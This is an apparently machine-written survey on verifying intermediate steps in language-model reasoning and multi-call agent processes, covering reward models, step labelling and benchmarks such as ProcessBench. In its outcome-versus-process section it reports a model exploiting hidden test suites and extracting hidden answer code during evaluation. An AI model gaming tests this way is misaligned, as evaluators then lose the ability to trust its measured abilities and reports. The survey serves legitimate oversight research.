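# Evaluating intermediate outputs in language models: how far verifiers of single-prompt reasoning chains carry over to processes of many calls

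## Reasoning chains, multi-call processes and intermediate artefacts

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and writes a text in response. One such exchange is a call. When a problem needs working out, the model usually writes out its steps before the answer. Researchers call this a chain of thought, though "single-prompt chain" is more exact, since all of it is in one response to one prompt. Chains contain mistakes, and researchers use verifiers to catch them. A verifier is a model, a program or a person that judges whether a step, a chain or an answer is correct.

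Research on verifiers that judge single steps has mostly used single-prompt reasoning chains, usually in mathematics. A typical problem is a few lines long, and its solution perhaps ten paragraphs. Many systems now spread a task over dozens or thousands of calls. One call writes a plan, others search for documents, extract passages or write code, and later calls use their outputs. People who run such systems would like to check these intermediate outputs before the process ends. Step verifiers from mathematics are an obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether they still work in this setting.

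### Two examples

In *Verify to Amplify*, a theoretical paper on learning such verifiers, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) mention the problem of finding y ≥ 1 such that √(y−1) = 4. A full solution takes three steps.

1. Square both sides: (√(y−1))² = 4².
2. Simplify: y − 1 = 16.
3. Add 1 to both sides: y = 17.

A verifier in their sense reads the problem and the steps so far, and outputs "yes" if the last step follows validly from everything before it, assuming all of that is correct. It does this for step 1, then for steps 1 and 2 together, then for all three. The first "no" marks the first error. If step 2 had read y − 1 = 8, the verifier should stop there, even though the next line, y = 9, would follow from it.

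The second example is adapted from work at Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads a paper about a medical trial and reports whether the trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The paper defines a placebo as anything researchers give the control group to mimic the treatment without its active ingredient, so it need not be a pill. The finished system makes many calls for each paper: it ranks paragraphs by comparing them in pairs, describes each group in the trial, checks whether each paragraph points to a placebo, and combines the results. A simplified version with three calls is enough here. Suppose the paper reports a trial of a video about drowning.

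1. Find the sections of the paper that describe the trial arms, meaning the groups to which the researchers assigned participants. Output: five paragraphs.
2. Extract the arms from those paragraphs. Output: a drowning video and a dog bite video.
3. Decide whether one of the arms is a placebo. Output: yes, a video about dog bites.

This is a multi-call process, in which a system carries out a task through several calls, with or without tools, and the outputs of some calls feed others. The five paragraphs and the list of two videos are intermediate artefacts, a term that covers anything a process produces before its final answer and may use later, including plans, summaries, code files and search results. A run is one execution from task to final answer, so the same three calls on a different paper make a different run. The trace is the record of a run and contains whatever prompts, responses,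 tool calls and tool results were logged. If the log for the first call contains "5 paragraphs found" but not the paragraphs themselves, nobody can check later whether they were the right five.

The term "chain" can be confusing in this literature. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) uses it for processes of many calls, where the output of one call must affect the input to the next. It excludes chain of thought, which packs all its tasks into a single call. The distinction is sound, and one of the paper's case studies compares the two approaches. It used the same procedure for shortening a text (find wordy passages, fix them, verify the fixes) as instructions inside one prompt and as a workflow that averaged about 127 calls. The one-prompt version cost less and did worse. Although both versions specify the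 same steps, a verifier has only one response to read in the one-prompt version, compared with more than a hundred in the workflow, each with its own prompt.

### From one response to several agents

The cases lie at different distances from three lines of algebra. The drowning question can stand in for all of them.

Reasoning about a paper is closest to solving an algebra problem when the model does it in a short chain within one response. A user pastes the paper into the prompt, asks the model to think step by step, and gets five sentences of reasoning and an answer. The prompt is far longer than an algebra problem, but a verifier can still read everything the model read.

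Long reasoning in one response is a little further from a simple reasoning chain. The model writes thousands of words, mistakes the dog bite video for a second treatment, drops that idea, checks the methods section again and comes back. (Papers often call this a "reasoning trace", which is different from the trace of a run.) There is still one prompt and one text, but a wrong sentence may belong to an attempt that the model later gave up, and it is not clear whether a verifier should count it as an error.

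The three calls listed above form a fixed workflow, because a developer chose them and their order in advance. Each call therefore has its own prompt and a known task, and a verifier can check its output against that task.

In a tool-using agent, the model chooses the next action itself. It might search the paper, open a trial registry, run a script to compare the two, and search again because the script failed. The number and order of steps differ from run to run, and the trace includes text that no model wrote, such as a registry entry or an error message.

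A process with several agents is the furthest from a single-prompt reasoning chain. One agent reads the paper, another reads the registry, and a third reconciles their reports. Each agent sees only part of the material, and the error may be something that one agent left out of its report to another.

The ordering is rough, and the number of calls is a poor substitute for it. The largest workflow that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built sorts a list of items into a tree of categories and averaged about 18,898 calls per run. Most of those calls compare one item with one category, and each such comparison is easier to check than an ambiguous decision by an agent that took four actions.

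### Judging the outcome and judging the process

Outcome evaluation checks only the final answer, while process evaluation checks the steps that led to it. The two can disagree even on the algebra problem. Suppose a model squares both sides, writes y − 1 = 18, and then subtracts 1 instead of adding it, which gives y = 17. The answer is right but steps 2 and 3 are wrong, so outcome evaluation accepts the solution and process evaluation rejects it at step 2.

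The drowning run can also fail if the first call misses the paragraph that mentions the dog bite video. The second call then lists only one arm, and the third concludes from that list that there was no placebo. Neither of these calls makes a mistake with the input it has, but the final answer is wrong. Checking that answer catches the error if somebody knows the true answer, but doesn't show where the error began. An earlier, simpler system at Ought failed in roughly this way. Reppert and colleagues found that in all 14 trials it misclassified, it had missed the passage that stated the placebo most clearly.

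Outcome checks are often good enough. Reppert and colleagues, who favour judging the process, grant that people can readily tell good outputs from bad ones for simple questions, summaries and small pieces of code. They worry about harder tasks, such as long-range forecasting. The quality of a long-range forecast depends on the assumptions, evidence and reasoning behind it, and nobody can wait for the outcome before using the forecast. They argue that if feedback never covers the process, a model may learn to produce forecasts that look systematic but are worse in exactly the ways that are hard to measure. They also expected models to exploit gaps in outcome-only feedback.

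METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave examples of that second expectation in its June 2026 summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR reported that the model's measured ability depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated such attempts. Two evaluators could therefore give the model quite different scores for the same final submissions, depending on how each judged the intermediate work.

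### What the judgements are for

People usually judge intermediate outputs to find faults, choose between candidates or train a model. These uses make different demands on a verifier.

To repair a fault, a developer needs to know where it occurred, for example that the first call missed a paragraph. Knowing only that the run failed is of little help. Reppert and colleagues distinguish a few situations that are easily confused. A developer may want to improve the system between runs, with the correct answers available. A system may need to catch an error during a run. A user may only want to know whether to trust an answer. In the last two situations, the verifier normally has no correct answer for comparison and must judge the work's internal logic and consistency.

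Choosing between candidates requires a ranking. In best-of-N selection, a model writes, say, sixteen solutions to the same problem, and the system keeps the one that the verifier scores highest. Systems can also rank partial solutions and drop bad ones before completing them. The verifier's scores can all be too high, as long as better candidates score above worse ones.

Training is the most demanding use of a verifier. The verifier's judgements become the reward, so training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, including chains it accepts by mistake. Balcan and colleagues build their theory around this feedback loop. As the model adapts to the verifier, it starts to produce chains unlike those the verifier was trained on, so the verifier's accuracy on old chains guarantees little about its accuracy on new ones.

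They also argue that a verifier does more harm by accepting a wrong step than by rejecting a correct one, because the system builds on the accepted error but can often just have the model retry a rejected step. That seems right for a paragraph of algebra, which is quick to rewrite, but less so for an agent whose last step took an hour of computing or sent somebody an email.

### The scale, and the question

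A single run can take thousands of calls. One workflow that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built in 2023 writes a short story by drafting scenes, proposing changes, voting on them and revising. It averaged 2,398 calls per story, while the plain request they compared it with took one.

Agents are usually measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the 50% time horizon, the task length, in hours of work by a human expert, at which METR predicts that a model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model it had measured by then. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR says measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it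 had at the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a newer update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal's account is second-hand and relies on The Information.

These hours describe how hard the task is for a person. An agent that succeeds typically takes several times less time. The hours also come mainly from software work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts the horizon for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower. For verification, METR's idea of a long task matters more than the exact figure. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up and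 solve them separately. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A verifier checking one step of such a run may need much of the history to judge whether the step was sensible.

Separate calls make it easier to establish that an answer depended on the reasoning. Reppert and colleagues point out that when a model writes its reasoning and its answer in one response, nobody can verify this dependence. When a separate call receives the reasoning and nothing else from which it could solve the task, the dependence is certain. If the third call in the drowning run receives only the list of arms, its answer depends on that list, so checking the list tests something that affected the answer.

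Most of the other differences make the verifier's job harder. Balcan and colleagues explicitly assume that a verifier can check each step locally, given the problem and the steps before it. This is true for √(y−1) = 4. The solution is a single text, and the verifier has the same problem and earlier lines that the model had when it wrote the next one. "Correct" also means the same thing for every line, that it follows from the problem and the earlier lines.

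A verifier that works on ten paragraphs of mathematics deals with one text, one context and one kind of correctness. The drowning run has more than one of each, though it is only three calls long. Its text is spread over three prompts and three responses. The third call may not be given the paper, so a verifier that reads only that call finds nothing wrong with it, while a verifier that reads the whole trace has information the call did not have. The standard of correctness also changes between calls: the first should miss nothing relevant, the second should report the paragraphs faithfully, and the third should draw a sound conclusion.

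## How verifiers of a single-prompt chain work

The verifiers people hope to carry over to longer processes all do roughly the same job, but they differ in what they are trained on and in whether they generate any text before giving a verdict.

### The task

Balcan and colleagues write the step-by-step check from the algebra example as a function h(x, τ), where x is the problem and τ is the chain up to and including the step being checked. The function returns YES or NO for that step, on the assumption that the earlier steps are correct. Running h on each step of a complete chain in order gives the position of the first NO, if there is one.

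Once a chain contains an error, the definition allows h to return anything on the steps after it. If step 2 of the √(y−1) = 4 solution reads y − 1 = 8, h must return NO on that step but may return either answer on the next one, y = 9. The definition also doesn't require steps to make progress toward a solution. A chain that goes from y − 1 = 16 to 16 = y − 1 and back again passes every check without ever finding y. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it matters more when checking a mathematical proof than when checking that no action in a plan is unsafe.

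### Learning a verifier, in theory

The correct verifier h is not known in advance, so a system has to learn it. In the theory of Balcan and colleagues, the learner receives a problem and a chain in each round and names the position of the first error, or declares that there is none. An expert then reveals the true position. Naming a position too late is a soundness mistake, because the learner has accepted a wrong step, and naming one too early is a completeness mistake. The chains can come from anywhere, including a model that is adapting to the verifier, but the theory assumes that the learner starts with a class of candidate verifiers and that one of them is perfect.

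Suppose there are 1,024 candidates. A learner that goes with the majority of the candidates not yet ruled out makes at most 10 mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only if all the remaining candidates accept it. In the worst case, each of its mistakes eliminates only one candidate, so it makes 1,023 mistakes. This happens, for example, when each candidate rejects exactly one chain and no two reject the same one, because the learner then has to reject every chain that might be the bad one. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, it can accept every chain until it wrongly accepts one, and that mistake identifies the bad chain.

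Their main theorem generalises this trade-off. For any class of verifiers and any limit on soundness mistakes, it gives the lowest total number of mistakes that a deterministic learner can guarantee. This number equals a combinatorial quantity they call the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension.

They also prove that a learned verifier can make a weak generator much stronger. A model that has a 50% chance of writing a correct next step after any correct partial solution may complete a ten-step solution only about once in a thousand attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the system can try each step up to twenty times, it fails to finish only about once in 100,000 attempts. A learned verifier makes errors, and the theorem separates their effects. Soundness errors bound how often the system outputs a wrong solution, while completeness errors mostly make the system answer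 "I don't know" more often. The result needs a notion of correctness that includes progress, because every accepted partial solution must still have a correct continuation.

Training a verifier on records of an expert verifier working with the generator also carries a risk in theory. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the records contain no examples of how the generator behaves after a wrongful rejection. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that starts proposing a particular wrong step after such a rejection. A learner trained on m of these records either rejects correct steps at a constant rate or lets errors through at a rate of order d/m, where d measures the richness of the class of verifiers. Training on the learner's own interactions with the generator lowers the rate of missed errors to about 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.

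These results all assume that the class contains a perfect verifier and that a step can be checked locally. Nobody knows how close a neural network trained on mathematics comes to meeting the first condition. The theorems are more useful for showing which mistakes to worry about than for predicting how accurate an actual verifier will be.

### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers alone. Each training chain has one label c, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model reads the problem and the whole chain and outputs p, its estimate of the probability that c = 1. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy, averaged over the training chains:

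loss = −[c log p + (1 − c) log(1 − p)]

An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer was right and 2.30 if it was wrong, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ORM can use the intermediate steps, since it reads them. It has to learn on its own which of them matter. Some of its labels are also misleading. The solution that has y − 1 = 18 and then subtracts where it should add gets c = 1, because it ends at the correct answer, 17.

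A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label zₜ for each step t, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one. After each step it outputs a probability pₜ from the problem and the chain up to that point. The loss is the same cross-entropy, averaged over steps:

loss = −(1/T′) Σ [zₜ log pₜ + (1 − zₜ) log(1 − pₜ)], for t = 1 to T′

Here T′ is the position of the first incorrect step, or the length of the chain if there is none. In the chain with y − 1 = 8, the first two lines are labeled 1 and 0, and the third is not used in training. If the PRM gives 0.95 to the first line and 0.30 to the second, the loss is (0.05 + 0.36)/2, or about 0.20.

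*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that compared the two kinds of model, gave practical reasons for labelling steps only up to the first error. Labelling costs less that way, and the comparison with ORMs is cleaner. Both kinds of supervision then carry the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Lee and colleagues describe a stronger assumption behind the same formula, common in the literature, that every step after an error is incorrect. *AutoPRM* (2024), for instance, had annotators find the first significant error and then labelled everything after it incorrect. Labelling y = 9 incorrect in this way teaches the model that a valid subtraction is a mistake, whereas stopping at the first error leaves that step unlabelled.

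Ranking whole solutions requires combining the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, while Lee and colleagues took the minimum. Errors in the combined score grow with the length of the chain.

The 2023 results of Lightman and colleagues made PRMs popular. They drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem from a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 and kept the one with the highest score. Selecting by PRM score solved 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote over the final answers. On recent exams in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

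The two models in that comparison had trained on different solutions, so the team ran a second experiment with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Step labels again produced the better verifier. An ORM also did better with labels from the large PRM than with labels from a final-answer check, presumably because the PRM caught solutions that reached the right answer by luck. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had earlier found the two approaches about equal on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attributed that result to the small amount of step supervision in the earlier study, an explanation that fits the trend in their own data.

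### Written analyses and prompted checks

The models described so far output only a number. A generative verifier writes an analysis before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues present two versions. A generative ORM discusses the solution and ends with "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer is correct. A generative PRM gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it judges incorrect, and then gives a verdict on the whole solution.

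Human-written analyses are scarce, so developers generate them with another language model. They prompt it to check a solution and keep the analysis only if its verdict matches the known label. For a generative PRM, the step verdicts must match the step labels up to the first error. Developers then train the verifier on these analyses with the standard language-modelling loss, which is −log of the probability the verifier gives to each successive token. To score a new solution, the system samples several analyses, divides the probability of "Yes" at each verdict position by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", and averages the results. For example, three analyses that give 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 produce a score of 0.6.

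The filter checks verdicts but not the reasons for them. An analysis with the correct verdict that y − 1 = 8 is wrong would pass the filter and become training data even if its reason was that 4² is 12, when 4² is 16. Even so, in Lee and colleagues' mathematics tests, generative verifiers beat those that only output scores, and score-only PRMs beat score-only ORMs. In their wider test across 14 subjects, however, the score-only PRM did about as well as the score-only ORM, the generative PRM was not competitive, and the generative ORM was the most reliable of the four.

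Some verifiers need no training. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) has a language model check its own steps using the same instructions for every task. In separate prompts, the model judges whether a step is relevant to the problem and whether it contradicts an earlier step. For arithmetic, the model extracts each calculation and a program executes it. The method samples each check several times and averages the answers. It adds a fourth score for perplexity, which measures how predictable the step's wording is to the model. It then combines scores across steps with a geometric mean and across checks with a weighted average.

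The paper illustrates the need for this with a word problem in which Mr Benson buys 12 tickets at $40 each and gets a 5% discount on each ticket beyond the tenth. The sample solution calculates what another customer paid, gives the discount per ticket first as $2 and then as $0.02, and works out 480 − 2 × 2 as 478, but it concludes correctly that he paid $476. A check of the final answer alone would miss all these faults.

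Falcon-40B-Instruct wrote 40 chains per problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, picking the chain with the best combined score gave 45.9% accuracy, against 29.2% for a random chain and 40.5% for the chain with the lowest perplexity. The method beat a random chain on all nine datasets and the lowest-perplexity chain on six, losing to the latter on tracking coin flips, joining last letters, and one set of common-sense questions. A sound step must pass every check, but a step that passes them all may still be unsound. The arithmetic check can verify 12 × 40 = 480, but a program cannot evaluate y − 1 = 16 without knowing y. In the √(y−1) problem, the method could catch y − 1 = 8 only as a contradiction of the previous line.

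### Where step labels come from

Training a process reward model (PRM) requires a label for every step, which the final answer doesn't provide. The most direct source of these labels is people. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the correct final answer but didn't see a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one way of solving the problem. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items.

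One model wrote all the solutions in the dataset, and the researchers mostly chose ones that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current PRM, so the dataset isn't a random sample of model reasoning. They estimated from simulations that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Only 14% of the solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. The dataset is good for teaching a verifier about that model's convincing mistakes, but what the verifier learns may not apply to other models.

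*Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores steps without human labellers. A model completes a partial solution several times, and the partial solution's last step is scored by the share of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the right final answer. The table applies this method to three possible second lines of a solution to √(y−1) = 4, using invented numbers and eight rollouts for each line.

| Second line | Does it follow? | Rollouts that reach 17 | Score |
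|---|---|---|---|
| y − 1 = 16 | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| y − 1 = 8 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 |
| (y − 1)² = 256 | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

Two of the rollouts from y − 1 = 8 correct the error. The line (y − 1)² = 256 is valid, since it only squares both sides once more, but it leads to a quadratic equation that this imaginary model usually gets wrong. The invalid line therefore scores higher than the valid one, and with a cut-off at 0.2, the method would mislabel both. The method measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from that point, which depends on how good the model is and how hard the rest of the problem is.

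Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise both parts of this objection in *ProcessBench*. Rollout labels depend on the model that wrote the continuations and may not suit steps by another model. Models also often reach the right answer through a wrong step, so the method rewards wrong steps. Among the solutions with correct answers in their data, human experts found an error in 3.5% of those on GSM8K and 51.8% of those on Omni-MATH, which consists of olympiad-level problems. The labels are thus probably least reliable on hard problems, where people most want them.

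Measuring a step's chance of leading to a correct answer can still be useful when the aim is to pick a correct solution. *Math-Shepherd* raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1% by using its verifier as a training reward, and to 89.1% by also using it to choose between solutions. However, a low score does not necessarily mean that the step is wrong.

The more recent *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labelled steps by having a language model check each solution 16 times, without the right answer, and taking the majority verdict on each step. The majority verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Giving the checker the right answer produced worse training data than the majority vote. The checker then tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and to reject sound steps in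 solutions that did not.

*LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary prose. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains a PRM on final-answer labels alone, relying on the training method to identify the faulty steps. However, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that human step annotations still mattered a great deal for locating errors, and that a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly at it.

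### Steps that need evidence

Unlike the algebra example, many chains contain facts that have to be looked up, even short chains written in a single response. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, built a dataset called REVEAL around this difference. Annotators first decided whether a step was relevant to the question. They then sorted the steps into two types, which can overlap: attribution steps, which state something that needs an outside source, and logic steps, which draw a conclusion from what came before.

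One example in REVEAL compares the populations of Texas and California. The chain gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures. REVEAL therefore marks the logic as correct and leaves the error to the check against sources. If a verifier returns only one YES or NO per step, its designers have to choose whether that answer judges the logic or the facts.

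Annotators compared the claim in each attribution step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and recorded whether the paragraphs fully supported, partly supported, did not support or contradicted it. For logic steps, they judged whether the step followed from the earlier ones, assuming all stated facts were true. They treated a logic step's correctness as undefined if an earlier logic step was incorrect.

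The main part of the dataset has 1,002 chains with 3,360 steps, an average of 3.4 per chain. It contains 1,979 attribution steps and 1,250 logic steps, so most steps in ordinary question answering need evidence from outside the chain. Only 200 chains were correct throughout. Annotators also found the labelling hard. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.49 for attribution and 0.46 for logic, and the researchers moved 18% of the chains to a separate set because annotators could not agree on a label for at least one step. The verifiers of the time had particular trouble with logic steps, so giving them evidence would have solved only part of the problem.

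In the drowning example, extracting the two videos from five paragraphs is an attribution step. Concluding that the dog bite video is a placebo is mostly a logic step, but it also requires someone to supply a definition.

### ProcessBench

For years researchers judged PRMs mainly by best-of-N selection. The results depend on both the verifier and the model that wrote the candidates, and they don't show whether the verifier can find a mistake. Zheng and colleagues made ProcessBench to test that directly. It contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions, written by 12 models, to problems from four sources ranging from GSM8K to olympiad mathematics. The verifier has to give the position of the earliest error or report that there is none. One problem is to find n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ),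 which has the wrong sign, so the verifier should give the position of that step.

Models use line breaks inconsistently, so the researchers had a language model re-divide every solution into paragraphs that each made a complete logical step. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics then looked for the first error. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the researchers dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed, which happened with about 30% of solutions. Unlike the PRM800K labellers, these experts saw a reference solution, because they hesitated too much without one. Finding the first error in hard mathematics is evidently difficult even for experts. For faulty solutions to Omni-MATH problems, the first three agreed in only 47.8% of the cases that stayed in the benchmark.

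The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero, because its accuracy is 100% on correct solutions but 0% on faulty ones. A verifier with 90% accuracy on correct solutions and 50% on faulty ones scores 64.

The first results, from December 2024, are now mainly of historical interest. These are some of them.

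| Verifier | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels held up much better on hard problems than the other PRMs. The Skywork model comes from the same Qwen2.5-Math family, so the base model alone is unlikely to explain the gap. I think the bottom row is more striking, because o1-mini beat every PRM by more than 30 points with no special training as a verifier.

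Later papers have improved trained PRMs without changing that picture much. Rahman and colleagues reached 67.5 with a 14-billion-parameter model and compared it favourably with GPT-4o, but o1-mini had already scored 20 points higher. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports gains of 8 to 14 points over a prompted judge without using step labels, and notes that finding errors is generally harder than recognising correct solutions. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), labels from an information-theoretic measure led to better scores than rollout labels. In the September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an older model with large-scale step supervision, still ranked first overall.

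Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off for the Skywork models by what worked best on the GSM8K part of the benchmark, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* set its cut-off at 0.5. Prompted models also vary in how many attempts they get. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tests general models alongside PRMs on ProcessBench and on a new set of logic and science problems. The o1-mini result is almost two years old and probably underestimates the strongest general models of 2026. ProcessBench may not have much room left to distinguish such models, because o1-mini already averaged 87.9 in 2024 and some labels among the hardest problems are doubtful.

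### Assumptions built into these methods

The methods rely on six assumptions. All six hold for √(y−1) = 4, which is partly why the example is easy to work with.

1. The chain is one text. The squaring, the simplification and the addition are all in one response, so anyone who has the response has the whole solution. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, treat single-turn reasoning as the special case of sequential interaction in which the model acts only once. In those terms all three lines belong to a single action, and a PRM scores parts of an action.

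2. Steps end at line breaks. Lee and colleagues split at blank lines, *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* at every new line, and Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line. This works for the algebra because each line does one thing. If the model had written "squaring gives y − 1 = 8, so y = 9" on one line, the verifier could reject the line but not say which half was wrong.

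3. The verifier sees the whole prefix. To check y − 1 = 16, it needs the problem and the line (√(y−1))² = 4², and it has both. Without them, y − 1 = 16 is neither right nor wrong. *GPRM* (2026) gives the verifier the later steps too, so that it can check whether they make reasonable use of the current one. That is more information, but a system that wants to judge y − 1 = 16 during a search must first complete the solution.

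4. The prefix is enough to decide correctness. Whether 4² is 16 doesn't depend on a document, a database or what happens next. REVEAL shows that this fails in single-prompt chains as soon as they state facts. For agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes, the correctness of an action is not clear-cut and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

5. A chain does not recover from an error. Suppose the model writes y − 1 = 8 and y = 9, then tries y = 9 in the original equation, sees that √8 is not 4, goes back and gets 17. The reasoning ends well, but the first-error rule still rejects it at step 2. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, which counts all steps after the first error as incorrect when it evaluates its PRM, concedes that this may not match how reasoning really goes.

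6. There are few steps. The algebra has three, REVEAL chains average 3.4, and the averages in the various parts of ProcessBench run from about five to nine. If a verifier judges each step correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three lines of the algebra right about 86% of the time, and the figure falls with every line that the solution adds.

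## What counts as a step, and when a step is wrong

Even in single-prompt chains, blank lines do not reliably divide the text into steps, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide the solutions in ProcessBench. They could do this because each solution was a single text.

Nobody can repair the log of a run that way. It contains prompts, responses, tool calls, results, error messages and bookkeeping, in a layout that depends on the software running the agent. A blank line in the log may come from a web page the agent opened. Anyone building a verifier for runs must choose which units it will judge and define what makes a unit wrong.

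### Four possible units

Suppose a tool-using agent works on the drowning question. It searches the paper for "placebo" and finds nothing, then searches for "control group" and gets five paragraphs. It extracts two arms from them and answers that the dog bite video is a placebo.

The simplest unit is a single call to the model. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge agents' steps, counts each message from the agent as one step. The drowning agent wrote four messages, so its run has four steps. The log records where each message begins and ends, so the boundaries between steps are clear. But a message can contain a claim about the last result, a new plan and several tool calls. *ParaRecover* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that call tools in parallel and must find and repair their own faulty steps. If such an agent sends three searches in one message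 and misspells the name of the trial in one of them, a single label for the message doesn't show which search went wrong.

A step can also include an action's result, as in *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), which defines a turn as one agent action plus the observation that comes back. The search for "placebo" and its empty result are then one step. This makes sense because a query is hard to judge without seeing what it found.

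Unclear step boundaries can also make errors hard to locate. Mazaheri and Mazaheri asked eight models to name the agent decision that first introduced an unrecoverable error in a short trace. The models named the exact step in only 9% to 15% of cases but came within one step in 77% to 94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that some models counted from 1 instead of 0, or chose the observation that revealed the error instead of the action that caused it. The data are weak evidence about real agents, since one language model wrote all the traces and labels and no person validated them. Short traces also make it easier to come within one step by chance. In a five-step trace with a randomly placed error, a random guess does so 52% of the time.

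The subtask is a larger unit. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides runs into spans, which are continuous stretches of work on one local objective. A new span begins when the agent changes its search target, its set of candidates or the condition it is checking. Retries and reworded queries stay in the same span, so the two searches in the drowning run count as one attempt to find the arms. The 1,000 runs in the benchmark average about 12 spans each. A reader can manage that many, but somebody has to draw the boundaries, and a span with one mistake among ten sound actions gets the same label as one that is wrong throughout.

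The last candidate is the artefact, which Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026) define in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* as an explicit object that can be checked, such as an equation, a citation, or a version of some code with a record of its execution. Their verifier scores the artefact and assigns the score to the step that produced it. The score depends only on the artefact and the records needed for the check, so rewording the surrounding text doesn't change it.

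In one example, an agent has to name an animated film with a song by Leah McFall. The first search produces nothing to check, so the verifier leaves it out of the score. The second search comes with a sentence quoted from a retrieved passage. The verifier checks that the sentence is in the passage and that the film it names matches the search.

Such checks can leave much of the reasoning untested. Another example asks for a sum over all integer arithmetic progressions that start at 4 and include 24 and 34. The verifier confirms four equalities, including 1 + 2 + 5 + 10 = 18. It doesn't check that the common difference must divide both 20 and 30, or that 1, 2, 5 and 10 are the only possible differences.

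In the fixed three-call version of the drowning run, most of these choices coincide because each call has one subtask and produces one artefact. They no longer coincide once an agent chooses its own actions.

### True, complete or useful

The standard of correctness depends on what a step produced. The table covers common types of artefact.

| Artefact | What "correct" means | What could check it |
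|---|---|---|
| Plan | Following it would probably complete the task, within the user's constraints and with the tools available | A person or model that knows the task and the tools; the success rate of runs that follow it |
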